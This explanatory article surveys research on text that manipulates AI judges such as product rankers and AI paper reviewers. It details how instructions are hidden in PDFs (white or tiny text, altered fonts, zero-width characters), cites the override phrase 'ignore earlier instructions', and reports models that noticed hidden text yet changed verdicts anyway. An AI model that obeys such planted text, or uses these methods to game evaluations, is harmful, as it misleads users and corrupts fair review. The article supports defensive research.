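# Adversarial text that manipulates AI rankers, recommenders and reviewers

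## AI systems that rank and review, and what counts as manipulating them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a very large body of text and produces output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Search engines and shops now use these models to recommend products, and employers use them to screen applications. Scientific conferences have started to use them on research papers. An AI judge is a model that scores, ranks, recommends, screens or reviews items based on text.

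Adversarial text here means wording intended to make an AI judge rate an item more highly than it otherwise would. A precursor is search engine optimization, the tuning of web pages to rank higher in search results. Unlike a search engine, an AI judge reads the whole text and responds to its arguments, its tone and sometimes its instructions.

The stakes depend on how much authority the AI judge has. AAAI, a large annual AI conference, took less than 24 hours to give an AI review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review for its 2026 edition. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that those reviews carried no score or recommendation and did not replace human reviewers. A shopping assistant's recommendation usually goes straight to the buyer, without a human reviewer in between.

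### How a model comes to judge a text

The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI judge as a function. It takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the items and, optionally, a reference such as a model answer. It can return a result (a score, a ranking or a label), an explanation, and feedback on how to improve the item.

In practice, the model receives its inputs as one long piece of text. In a typical example from *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2024), the text began with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, in this case to return a numbered list of recommendations. It then listed ten fictitious coffee machines, each with a name, description, price and rating, and ended with a shopper's request for an affordable machine. The input for a paper review has the same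 form but is longer. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave models the official review form of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, followed by the main text of a submission. The models returned strengths, weaknesses, questions, three sub-scores, a confidence level and a rating from 1 to 4.

The model receives the operator's instructions and the seller's product description as a single stream of tokens, which is part of why a sentence planted in a description can work like a command from the user.

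### Scoring one item, comparing two, ordering ten

In pointwise judging, an AI judge scores a single item, for example by reading one paper and returning a 4 out of 10. In pairwise judging, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In listwise judging, it reads a whole list, such as descriptions of ten coffee machines, and puts the items in order. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, add a setwise variant, in which the model repeatedly picks the best item from a small group until it has produced a ranking.

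Scoring answers and comparing them in pairs often give conflicting results. Li and colleagues note in their survey that a model may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4 and still fail to prefer A when it sees the two side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured the mismatch between scores and choices on 29 pairs of good answers with two older OpenAI models. On a ten-point scale, the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, with no significant difference overall, but the models still picked winners when they had to choose.

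The choice of method also changes what an attacker can exploit. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), pairwise judging is more sensitive to wordiness, tone and the order of the two items, while pointwise scoring is more vulnerable to adversarial responses. The methods also differ in how many calls they need. A listwise judge can rank ten coffee machines in one call, while comparing every pair takes 45 calls, or 90 if the operator runs each pair in both orders to cancel the effect of position.

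### What the person being judged controls

An attacker can usually change only one document. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a seller whose product competes with nine others. The seller can rewrite or add to their own listing, but cannot change the other nine listings, the shopper's query or the ranking model. An author who submits a paper to a conference is in much the same position, because they can change the paper but not the review form that sets the reviewer's task.

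The document also has to reach the judge. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) assume that a web page can influence an AI search engine only if the search returns it. Their own test pages ranked too low for that, so for most of their search tests they wrote queries that named their site. This shortcut is reasonable, but their success rates are for pages that the search already returns. Conference authors don't have this problem, since a reviewer who uses a model will normally give it the paper.

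Attackers also differ in how much they can learn about the judge. A white-box attacker can read the model's internal values, including the gradients that indicate which token changes would make a chosen output more likely. Kumar and Lakkaraju had this access because they attacked Llama-2, which anyone could download. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, as Nestaas and colleagues did when they attacked the live search engines Bing Copilot and Perplexity.

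An attacker with only black-box access can still prepare by practicing on a different model, even without knowing which model the reviewer uses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, rewrote abstracts to get better reviews from one AI reviewer and then submitted them to another. Fewer of the rewrites succeeded with the second reviewer, but those that did gained about as much as with the first.

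### A working definition

Text manipulates an AI judge when it shifts the verdict without a matching change in the merit of what is being judged. This definition generalizes one that Wang and colleagues use for research papers, where merit means the scientific evidence. For a product, merit is how well it meets the request. Kumar and Lakkaraju used text to push a $199 coffee machine to the top of the list for a shopper who wanted an affordable one, without changing the machine or its price.

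Many edits that raise a score fall outside the definition of manipulation. An author who corrects an analysis or adds an experiment has improved the paper, and Wang and colleagues say that clearer writing and a better account of limitations may also be real improvements. They caution that a higher score on unchanged content shows that the judge is sensitive to presentation but doesn't prove manipulation, because the new version may be easier to assess.

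The difficulty is that nobody can read merit off a dial. Li and colleagues put the condition in symbols. Let *V(x)* be the score that a consensus of responsible experts would give manuscript *x*, and *f(x)* the score from the AI reviewer. A manipulated version *x′* satisfies

|*V(x′)* − *V(x)*| ≤ *ε*, while *f(x′)* is much larger than *f(x)*,

where *ε* allows for the ordinary noise in human reviewing. They also require *x′* to read like normal scientific prose. It is a clean statement of the idea, but *V* is hypothetical, so the experiments need a stand-in. Li and colleagues changed only the abstract and left the rest of the paper alone. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, drew finer lines. In their setup an attacker may rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, provided no unsupported claim creeps in. Descriptions of methods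 and results may change in wording but must keep their facts. Data, tables, figures, equations and proofs stay exactly as they were. Rules like these hold the evidence fixed, though they leave room to argue about whether a better-framed paper is also a slightly better paper.

### Hidden instructions, optimized sequences and rewriting

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction in material that a model processes, which the model follows as if it came from its user. It is a hidden instruction if the writer conceals it from human readers, for example by using white or one-point type.

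An optimized text sequence is a string, found by automated search, that makes a model more likely to give a chosen output. It may look like gibberish and need not contain a request.

Presentation-only rewriting changes the visible wording and framing of a text but not its facts or evidence. A human reader sees the same text the model receives, and may notice nothing odd.

### How researchers measure the effect

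The simplest measure is the score shift, which is the mean rating after the change minus the mean rating before it. Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the text changed the verdict as intended. Researchers set quite different thresholds for success, so two success rates are rarely directly comparable.

| Study | The judge's job | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Score a paper out of 10 | Mean score rises by at least one point |
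| Li and colleagues | Score a paper out of 10 | Mean score rises; or it rises and passes a significance test |
| Yu and colleagues | Order ten listings | The attacker's listing lands in the top three |
| Yin and colleagues | Pick the best document or order a list | A document that was not the top choice in a clean run becomes the top choice |
| Nestaas and colleagues | Recommend a product | The answer recommends the product; or it also links to the product's page |

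Some of these measures are hard to interpret without a base rate. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the target listing reached the top three in 66.7% of cases when it carried fake first-person reviews. It also ranked there for 16.5% of queries with no attack, so the attack accounts for about 50 percentage points. Nestaas and colleagues reported both rates for a fictitious camera on Bing Copilot, which recommended it 34.0% of the time before the attack and 59.4% after.

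Another problem with before-and-after comparisons is that a model may answer the same question differently the second time. Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times and found that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. For many pairs the verdict never changed, but for the worst pair the rate reached 56%. A majority vote needed eleven repeats to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. The pairs were deliberately close, so verdicts should vary less when one option is clearly better.

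Scores also vary when a model reviews the same paper repeatedly. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had six models review the same ten papers ten times each, on a ten-point scale. The standard deviation within a paper was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If an edit has no effect, a single Gemini review after it will still score at least a point higher than a single review before it about 28% of the time, by a rough normal approximation. Averaging eight reviews before the edit and eight after reduces this to about 5%.

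The same study shows why it helps to count changed decisions in both directions. Macharla Vasu and colleagues rewrote 504 papers in two styles, one typical of native English writers and one typical of non-native writers. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted only the native version of 11.1% of the papers and only the non-native version of 10.9%. These rates are nearly equal, so reporting only the first would wrongly suggest a bias toward the native style.

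AI judges vary in how consistently they score the same text. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests factual questions with lists as answers, an AI judge gave 86% to 90% of the answers the same score in all five runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports a task on which the model Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. *APRES* (2026) found that an AI review committee, run twice with the same model, can agree with itself considerably more than human committees agree with each other. Consistent scoring lets researchers detect smaller shifts, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to test one wording against another.

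Tests of these attacks need two controls. The first is to keep the model version the same, since changing it can affect scores more than any attack does. Guo found that, on identical papers, the share on the accept side fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini. Rerunning the same version on a sample of 24 papers moved one to five of them across the line between accept and reject. The second control is to get fresh reviews of any abstract chosen for its score. If an attacker tries twenty abstracts and keeps the one that scores best, its score will look like a gain even when all twenty are equally good.

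### A worked example

Suppose an AI judge rates papers from 1 to 10, and an author rewrites one abstract. Eight reviews of the original give 4, 4, 5, 4, 3, 5, 4 and 4, a mean of 4.125. Eight reviews of the new version give 5, 4, 5, 4, 4, 5, 4 and 5, a mean of 4.5.

The rewrite succeeded if success requires only a higher mean. Li and colleagues' stricter definition also requires a significant result on a Wilcoxon rank-sum test. The test pools and ranks the sixteen ratings, then computes how often a random split into two groups of eight would favor the "after" group at least this strongly. For these ratings, that probability is about 21%, above the usual 5% cutoff, so the rewrite failed by the stricter definition.

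Now add four more invented papers.

| Paper | Ratings before | Ratings after | Change in mean | Chance of so large a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 4 5 4 3 5 4 4 | 5 4 5 4 4 5 4 5 | +0.375 | 21% |
| 2 | 3 4 4 3 4 4 3 4 | 5 5 4 5 5 6 5 5 | +1.375 | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 5 | 5 5 5 4 5 5 5 4 | +0.625 | 2% |
| 4 | 2 6 3 5 4 6 2 4 | 6 3 7 5 4 7 3 5 | +1.0 | 15% |
| 5 | 5 4 5 5 4 5 4 5 | 4 5 4 5 5 4 4 5 | −0.125 | no rise |

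The mean rises for four of the five papers, a success rate of 80%. Only papers 2 and 3 also pass the test, so the stricter rate is 40%. Yang and colleagues' threshold of one point also gives 40%, but it counts paper 4, whose result is noisy, instead of paper 3, whose rise is steady but smaller than one point.

The real results show a similar gap. With the best of three rewriting strategies, Li and colleagues raised the mean for more than 60% of papers, and about 38% also passed the test. The lower figure is more informative because a rewrite with no effect would still raise the mean for nearly half of the papers, leaving ties aside, and picking the best of three on the same reviews would push that share higher. The test limits chance passes to about 5% per rewrite, or at most 15% for three, which is well below 38%.

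## How hidden instructions reach a model and why it follows them

Suppose an author adds a line of white text to the margin of a paper's first page, telling any AI reviewer to recommend acceptance. A person who opens the PDF won't see the line, but a chatbot given the same file may receive it and act on it. This is an indirect prompt injection. In a direct one, the user types the instruction, usually to get around the operator's rules.

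### From the author's file to the model's input

A PDF page is more like a list of drawing instructions than a typed page. *IntraGuard* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) breaks each piece of text in the file into its characters, its appearance (such as font and size) and its coordinates on the page. A PDF viewer uses all of these to draw the page. Software that extracts text keeps the characters, uses the coordinates to work out the reading order, and drops most of the rest. The stored characters make up the text layer, and the format doesn't require them to match what a person sees. Searchable scans depend on this, because the visible page is an image and an invisible text layer makes it searchable.

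Ma and colleagues also trace what a typical chatbot does with an uploaded paper. A parsing library extracts the text and skips images and charts. A cleanup step removes repeated headers and watermarks, and cuts the end off documents that are too long. The system then splits the remaining text into passages of a few paragraphs each. When the user asks a question, the system adds the passages that best match it to the prompt.

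Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It*, write the model's input as

*X* = *s* ‖ *q* ‖ *T*,

where *s* is the system prompt, *q* is the user's request, *T* is the text extracted from the document, and ‖ joins the pieces end to end. Nothing in *X* records that one sentence of *T* was white.

A hidden line may still fail to reach the model, because the cleanup step may delete it or the system may not select the passage that contains it. Ma and colleagues argue that this happens more easily in a long academic paper than in a short document such as a résumé. But many current models can take in a whole paper at once, in which case they receive every line that remains after extraction.

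### Ways of hiding text

The simplest way to hide instructions is to match the color of the text to the background. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) documents papers that did this and also describes the use of microscopic type. Other writers put text beyond the edge of the page, underneath another object or in the file's metadata. Some use zero-width Unicode characters, which are invisible on the page.

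A suspicious reader can often find white text by selecting everything on the page, which highlights it, and tiny text by zooming in. Neither check reveals text hidden with an altered font.

*Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) explains the font trick in terms of codes, glyphs and fonts. A code is the number that stands for a character in the file, and a glyph is the shape that appears on the page. A font contains the glyphs and a table linking each code to one of them. An ordinary font links the code for "a" to a shape that looks like an "a", but an altered font can link it to any other shape. A file could store the word "cat" while the page shows "dog", if the font draws "c" as "d", "a" as "o" and "t" as "g".

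Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, used such a font to test AI reviewers. A person looking at the top of each paper would see something like a copyright notice, while text extraction produced an instruction to write a positive review. Close reading wouldn't reveal the instruction, because the visible letters are sharp, black and of normal size, and they highlight like any others. To detect the substitution, a reader would have to copy the passage into another program, or search for a visible word and get no match.

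### Extracted text against a picture of the page

Some systems give the model an image of each page instead of extracted text, or use optical character recognition (OCR) to read the words from that image. These systems start from what a person would see, and this changes which hidden lines reach the model.

| Where the words are | What a person sees | What text extraction returns | What a page image contains |
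|---|---|---|---|
| White type on a white page | Blank space | The hidden words | Blank space |
| Very small type | A speck or a thin line | The hidden words | Marks that may be too small to read |
| Off the page or under another object | Nothing | Often the hidden words | Nothing |
| Characters with no width | Nothing | The characters, unless cleanup removes them | Nothing |
| A font with altered shapes | Harmless words | The hidden words | Harmless words |
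| Drawn into a figure | The words, on a close look | Usually nothing | The words |

A tired reader and a text extractor can both miss a short instruction placed among the labels of a crowded diagram, but a model that receives the page as an image may read it. A system that uses both the image and the extracted text is exposed to instructions hidden in either.

Ma and colleagues say that chatbots mostly rely on text extraction because it costs less. The same model can therefore follow a hidden line in one product and never receive it in another. If a model gives the same review with and without a hidden instruction, it may have resisted the instruction, or the software may have dropped it, so researchers need to check the extracted text.

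### Why the model may comply

Developers train models to follow instructions in the text they receive, but that training doesn't by itself determine whose instructions take priority. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes instruction following (whether a model satisfies a given instruction) from instruction hierarchy (which instruction prevails when sources of different rank conflict). A model can be excellent at following instructions and still be poor at prioritizing conflicting ones.

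Chat systems mark where text comes from by putting tags around the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and the results of tools such as web search. These tags are part of the same stream of tokens as everything else. They also don't help much if a document arrives under the wrong tag. For example, when a reviewer pastes a paper into the chat box, the whole paper gets the same tag as the reviewer's own question.

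The way a sentence sounds may influence a model more than its tag does, even when the tag is correct. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate who the model treats as the source of each token. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the probes to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it processed a short conversation about gardening.

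With the correct tags in place, the passages of model reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. That average was 83% when the researchers removed all the tags and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. Even inside user tags, the passages registered as user text with a probability of only 2%, so their style had outweighed the label. The effect also appeared in the case that matters most for hidden instructions, where text sounds like a user but carries a tool tag. In one model, such text scored 87.6% as user text and 9.3% as tool output.

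Ye and colleagues then analyzed 1,000 attempts to make AI agents leak a file. The attack succeeded in 2% of the cases where the probes measured the least confusion about the source, and in 70% of those where they measured the most. This correlation could have other causes, but the researchers also tested style directly by rewording injected text so that it kept its argument but no longer imitated a trusted source. Its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

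In the same study, all but one of the models followed ordinary injections 0% to 2% of the time, which seems to conflict with the claim that models are bad at telling who is speaking. Ye and colleagues argue that models have learned to recognize familiar attacks without correctly perceiving their source, so this recognition fails when the wording is new. They point to human testers who reach success rates near 100% on models with almost perfect benchmark scores. If this is right, a model may catch a crude command to ignore its instructions but miss a polite note that reads like the conference's own guidance to reviewers. However, their experiments involved data theft and harmful requests, not reviews.

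### Teaching models to rank their instructions

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool, where the developer is whoever builds an application on the model. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of source *i*, counting down from the highest rank. Then

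*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any response satisfies both, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

In other words, the model follows a lower-ranked instruction only where it is compatible with everything above it.

This rule works well for a secret password, because no response can both keep the secret and reveal it, but it works less well for a review. If the user asks for a review with a rating from 1 to 10, and a hidden line in the paper asks for a favorable one, a favorable review with a rating of 9 satisfies both. Read literally, the rule therefore allows the model to follow the hidden line. Under a stricter principle, which Ye and colleagues describe as the purpose of the tool tag, the model may use outside content as information but never as instructions. The user can also create a conflict deliberately by asking for something incompatible with the hidden line. In Lin's own tests, hidden instructions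 didn't change the output when the request explicitly called for a negative review or critical comments.

It is also hard to train a model to rank instructions by priority. A model may fail a test because the task was too difficult, not because it ranked the instructions wrongly. If another model grades the answers, the model being trained can learn to fool it. A model can also score well by refusing anything suspicious.

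Guo and colleagues address these problems by using easy tasks that a short program can grade, such as answering in a fixed format or keeping a PIN secret. An attacker model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the model being trained break the rule, tests it on the current version of that model and revises it based on the result. The model being trained then answers the final message several times and is rewarded for the answers that pass. Because the attacker always tests against the latest version, the attacks get harder as the model improves. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, so a model that always refuses gets a low score.

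The method raised the average score of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests of robustness. Its score against human attackers who adapted to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. But in ordinary chat comparisons, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell modestly, from 71% to 66%.

The training leaves out tasks without a clear right answer because a program has to do the grading. No short program can check whether a review is kinder than the paper deserves, so resistance to that kind of influence has to carry over from the simpler tasks. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) divides tasks into goals and constraints, and finds that current training sets also neglect conflicts between goals. The conflict between "assess this paper" and "get this paper accepted" appears to be of this kind.

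### What the 2026 system cards report

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, show large gains in resistance to prompt injection in 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time in OpenAI's automated tests, and indirect attacks 3.77% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% robustness to indirect attacks for the next model, or a failure rate of 0.21%. When attackers had 15 attempts per scenario in a separate benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, they succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

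Much of this progress comes from training models against automated attackers. OpenAI uses one called GPT-Red, which found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

Anthropic's results also improved quickly. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without the company's safeguards and in 0.5% with them. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. The gap for Opus 4.8 calls for caution because a reviewer may use a model through other software that lacks those safeguards.

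These tests count cases in which an agent steals data, destroys files or spends money without permission, all plainly outside the user's request. A biased verdict is different, because a model that gives a weak paper a 7 instead of a 5 has still written the review the user asked for. Some of the new resistance should carry over to AI judges, but the cards don't show how much. In the tests by Li, Xiong and colleagues, resistance to a hidden instruction in a paper varied sharply between model families.

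### Hidden keywords are a different problem

Some hidden text contains no instruction. An applicant might list twenty programming tools in white type on a résumé, which adds apparent matches with the job description. A simple keyword filter would count these matches, and a language model might too.

Training a model to rank its instructions doesn't help here, because the list contains no instructions. The model can treat the résumé as information, as its developers intended, and still reach the wrong verdict because some of that information is false. A filter that searches for commands will miss the list for the same reason, but comparing the text layer with the visible page can catch both hidden commands and hidden lists. Hidden praise, such as a sentence stating that experts consider the applicant outstanding, falls between a command and a list. It contains no instruction, but it gives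 the model a conclusion as well as a match.

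## How far hidden instructions change AI peer reviews

One hidden sentence of praise can change an AI review, even if it contains no command. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) added a sentence in white text to a medical manuscript, calling the article excellent and recommending acceptance without revision. The three models they tested recommended acceptance almost every time with the sentence and never without it. Other researchers found much smaller effects, sometimes with the same models. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the experiments' methods.

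### One paper with planted flaws

Choi and colleagues used four versions of a single urology paper, one without flaws and three with errors planted in the methods, the results or the discussion. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini reviewed the versions 30 times in each condition, scoring them from 1 to 5. All three were small, cheap models that were already dated when the study appeared in January 2026.

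The hidden sentence raised the mean score from 2.50 to 5.00 with Gemini, from 3.14 to 4.85 with GPT-4o mini and from 4.00 to 4.99 with Claude. It also lowered the share of reviews that caught every planted flaw from 18.9% to 8.5%. Nearly all of that drop came from the version with flawed methods, where the share fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. In the other two flawed versions, the models caught every flaw less than 0.5% of the time, with or without the hidden text. The share of reviews that caught at least one flaw fell significantly only in the version with flawed results, from 74.4% to 62.2%. So the models could often still find a problem but recommended acceptance.

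The researchers also tried a stricter prompt that encouraged critical evaluation, but Claude and Gemini still recommended acceptance 100% of the time. GPT-4o mini almost never did, but it recommended only minor revision for every manuscript and gave higher scores than it had without the hidden text. The hidden text raised Gemini's score by 2.98 points under the strict prompt, compared with 2.50 under the neutral one. Because the scale ends at 5, a rise of 2.98 means the clean score had dropped to about 2. The strict prompt therefore made Gemini harsher on the clean manuscript but not on the manipulated one.

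Thirty repetitions show how consistently a model treats this one paper, but not how it treats others. In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues (2025) hid several sentences urging strong acceptance on every page of 400 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. GPT-4o mini's mean score for the ICLR papers rose only from 5.54 to 5.86 on a ten-point scale. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores, which had risen to the top of the scale in the urology test, didn't change significantly for either conference.

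It isn't clear why the results differ so much. Bonifazi and colleagues told the models to be rigorous and to apply the conference's real acceptance rate, but strictness hadn't protected Gemini in the urology test. Perhaps Gemini 2.0 Flash never received the white text, although Gemini 1.5 Flash did react to the same files, and its scores rose by 0.4 to 0.45 points. The attack also carried a risk for the author, because GPT-4o mini detected the hidden text in one paper and gave that paper a 1.

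### Models that report the text and change their verdict anyway

*Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested the obvious remedy, warning the model, on 180 manuscripts in cardiology and critical care. Half were preprints (papers posted before peer review) and half were already published in journals. In July and August 2025, four models first recommended acceptance or rejection for each unaltered manuscript. The researchers then inserted a sentence in white text between the abstract and the introduction, asking for the opposite verdict, and collected new recommendations. In a third round, they kept the hidden sentence but changed the reviewer's prompt, instructing the model to rely on its own evaluation, disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript and report any it found.

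The recommendation changed in 608 of 720 cases without the warning and in 553 of 720 with it.

| Model | Changed, no warning | Changed, with warning | Reported the hidden text when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

Many manuscripts appear in both of the last two columns. DeepSeek reported the hidden text in 110 manuscripts and kept its original verdict on only one, so it both reported the text and changed its verdict on at least 109. The same arithmetic gives at least 56 such cases for Gemini and 68 for Claude.

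A model can do this because the warning gives it two separate tasks, finding a suspicious sentence and ignoring it. Finding it is a search with a clear answer. Ignoring it is harder because the model has to produce the verdict it would have reached without the sentence, which is still in its input. Most of the hidden sentences also included a request for a detailed account of the paper's weaknesses. Nearly any medical study has some, so the model could support the requested verdict with real criticisms.

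Claude's results suggest another explanation, which is that it may have treated hidden text as misconduct and recommended rejection whatever the text asked for. Under the warning, it switched 67 of 148 manuscripts from acceptance to rejection, but only 3 of 32 from rejection to acceptance. It had already refused to review 19 manuscripts in the second round, citing ethical violations. When the hidden text asks for rejection, the data can't distinguish a model that obeys the text from one that punishes the author.

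Of the 720 hidden sentences, 643 pushed toward rejection, because they aimed to reverse the verdict and the models had accepted most of the clean manuscripts. A real author would want acceptance. For the 77 pushes toward acceptance, the published figures add up to 58 changed verdicts (75%) without the warning and 31 (40%) with it. For pushes toward rejection, the rate fell only from 86% to 81%. The overall figures therefore understate how much the warning helped against the kind of manipulation an author would try.

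Some of the changed verdicts are also noise, since each model reviewed each manuscript only once per condition. The researchers didn't repeat the clean reviews or test the warning on clean manuscripts. This hardly matters for DeepSeek, which accepted 177 of the 180 clean manuscripts and so wouldn't reverse every verdict by chance. Claude accepted 148. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with that acceptance rate would disagree about 29% of the time. Repeat reviews should agree much more often than that, but the 38.9% of verdicts Claude changed under the warning is still hard to interpret without either control.

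### Differences between model families

Li, Xiong and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of models. Their benchmark covers 12 models and 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. They used an altered font to hide an instruction at the top of each paper, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and give only a positive review. They then counted how many scores rose among papers that the model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction.

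| Model | Papers per conference first scored below 8 (approximate) | Share whose score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 40–130 | 73–74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80–210 | 26–96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20–90 | 36–78% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8–20 | 38–100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 160–300 | 9–13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 260–290 | 7–13% |

Hidden instructions raised review scores far more often with Gemini-3-Flash than with GPT-5.4, and the gap is too large for minor problems with the method to explain. About three quarters of the low-scoring papers received higher scores with Gemini-3-Flash, compared with 9.5% with GPT-5.4. Between 63% and 69% reached a score of 8 with Gemini, compared with at most 5% with GPT-5.4.

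Llama's percentages cover few papers because it initially gave nearly every paper at least an 8. Its 100% for ICLR 2023 describes about ten papers, and its 37.5% for ICLR 2025 probably means three out of eight. The set of low-scoring papers differs for each model. It contains only a few papers for a model that scores generously, but almost all of them for GPT-5.4.

The benchmark also lacks a base rate. Li, Xiong and colleagues counted the scores that rose but not those that fell, and they didn't review the clean papers a second time. They set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, but hosted models can still vary a little between runs, so some of GPT-5.4's 9.5% may be ordinary variation. This doubt is stronger for the written criticism. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a shorter list of weaknesses for 38% to 41% of papers, though its scores barely moved. The hidden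 instruction may have softened the reviews without changing the scores, as the researchers suggest, or a model asked twice for a list of weaknesses may often return a shorter one the second time.

A test with more repetitions supports the view that some recent models resist simple attacks. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) had models grade 72 student papers and 72 research papers out of 10, a task similar to peer review. They ran each condition ten times, for about 40,000 trials in all. Hidden demands for full marks had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.5 and very little on GPT-5.2, but raised GPT-4o mini's grades by nearly 20 percentage points on average. Some attacks raised Gemini 3 Pro's grades for the longer research papers by more than 10 percentage points, while others had no effect.

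The resistant models rarely told the user about the attack. The three recent model families mentioned it in 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.1%. These models ignored the hidden text without mentioning it, whereas Tomazini and colleagues had found models that reported the text and still followed it. A user therefore can't judge from a model's comments whether hidden text has affected the review.

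### The same model in different experiments

A model's family doesn't reliably predict how vulnerable it is to hidden instructions. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 hidden texts on eight models, using 1,136 papers, and counted an attack as successful if it raised the overall score by at least one point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most vulnerable of the eight, with an attack success rate of 80%. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 was hardly affected in the grading test, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the most resistant models in the benchmark.

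Sonnet may be weaker than the other two, but the design of the experiment could also explain the result. Zhao and colleagues say that an attacker can change only the paper, not the reviewer's prompt, but their formula for the attack adds the hidden text to that prompt. If the experiment followed the formula, the model received the text as part of its instructions, and the 80% is weak evidence about the effect of text hidden in a document.

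Results for GPT-5-mini show a similar gap between two studies. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025), an early study, tested ten models on 1,000 ICLR 2024 submissions. Adding a passage that called the paper really good and asked for high scores raised the share that GPT-5-mini rated on the accept side from 54% to 100%, so at least 46% of the papers must have moved up. In the 12-model benchmark, only 10% to 20% of GPT-5-mini's low-scoring papers moved up.

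For the main experiment, Keuper put this passage in the user's message, directly before the extracted paper, instead of hiding it in the PDFs. There it would look like a comment from the reviewer. The benchmark used a well-known attack phrase that developers have had plenty of time to train against. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

Praise had little room to raise acceptance in Keuper's tests because Gemini 2.5 Pro already put 94% of the papers on the accept side without any manipulation, compared with 43% for human reviewers. Praise could add at most six points. When Keuper called the papers really bad instead, the share dropped to zero, so the model was highly suggestible despite the modest effect of praise. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, also found little room for improvement when they tested a hidden prompt from real preprints on GPT-4o,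 using two rejected papers with five reviews each. One paper's average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7, and the other's stayed at 8. They then wrote stronger prompts, which generally worked.

Some models seem robust because they are bad at the task. In Keuper's test, DeepSeek-R1 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B barely reacted to the praise, but in 56% to 70% of reviews they also gave ratings that weren't on the form. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the model with the lowest attack success rate (46%) produced a usable review only about 62% of the time. Both studies therefore suggest that better instruction following makes a model easier to manipulate. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 don't fit that pattern, since they are far more capable than these small models and also more resistant. Capability probably makes a model easier to manipulate until its developer trains it to prioritize instructions by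 source.

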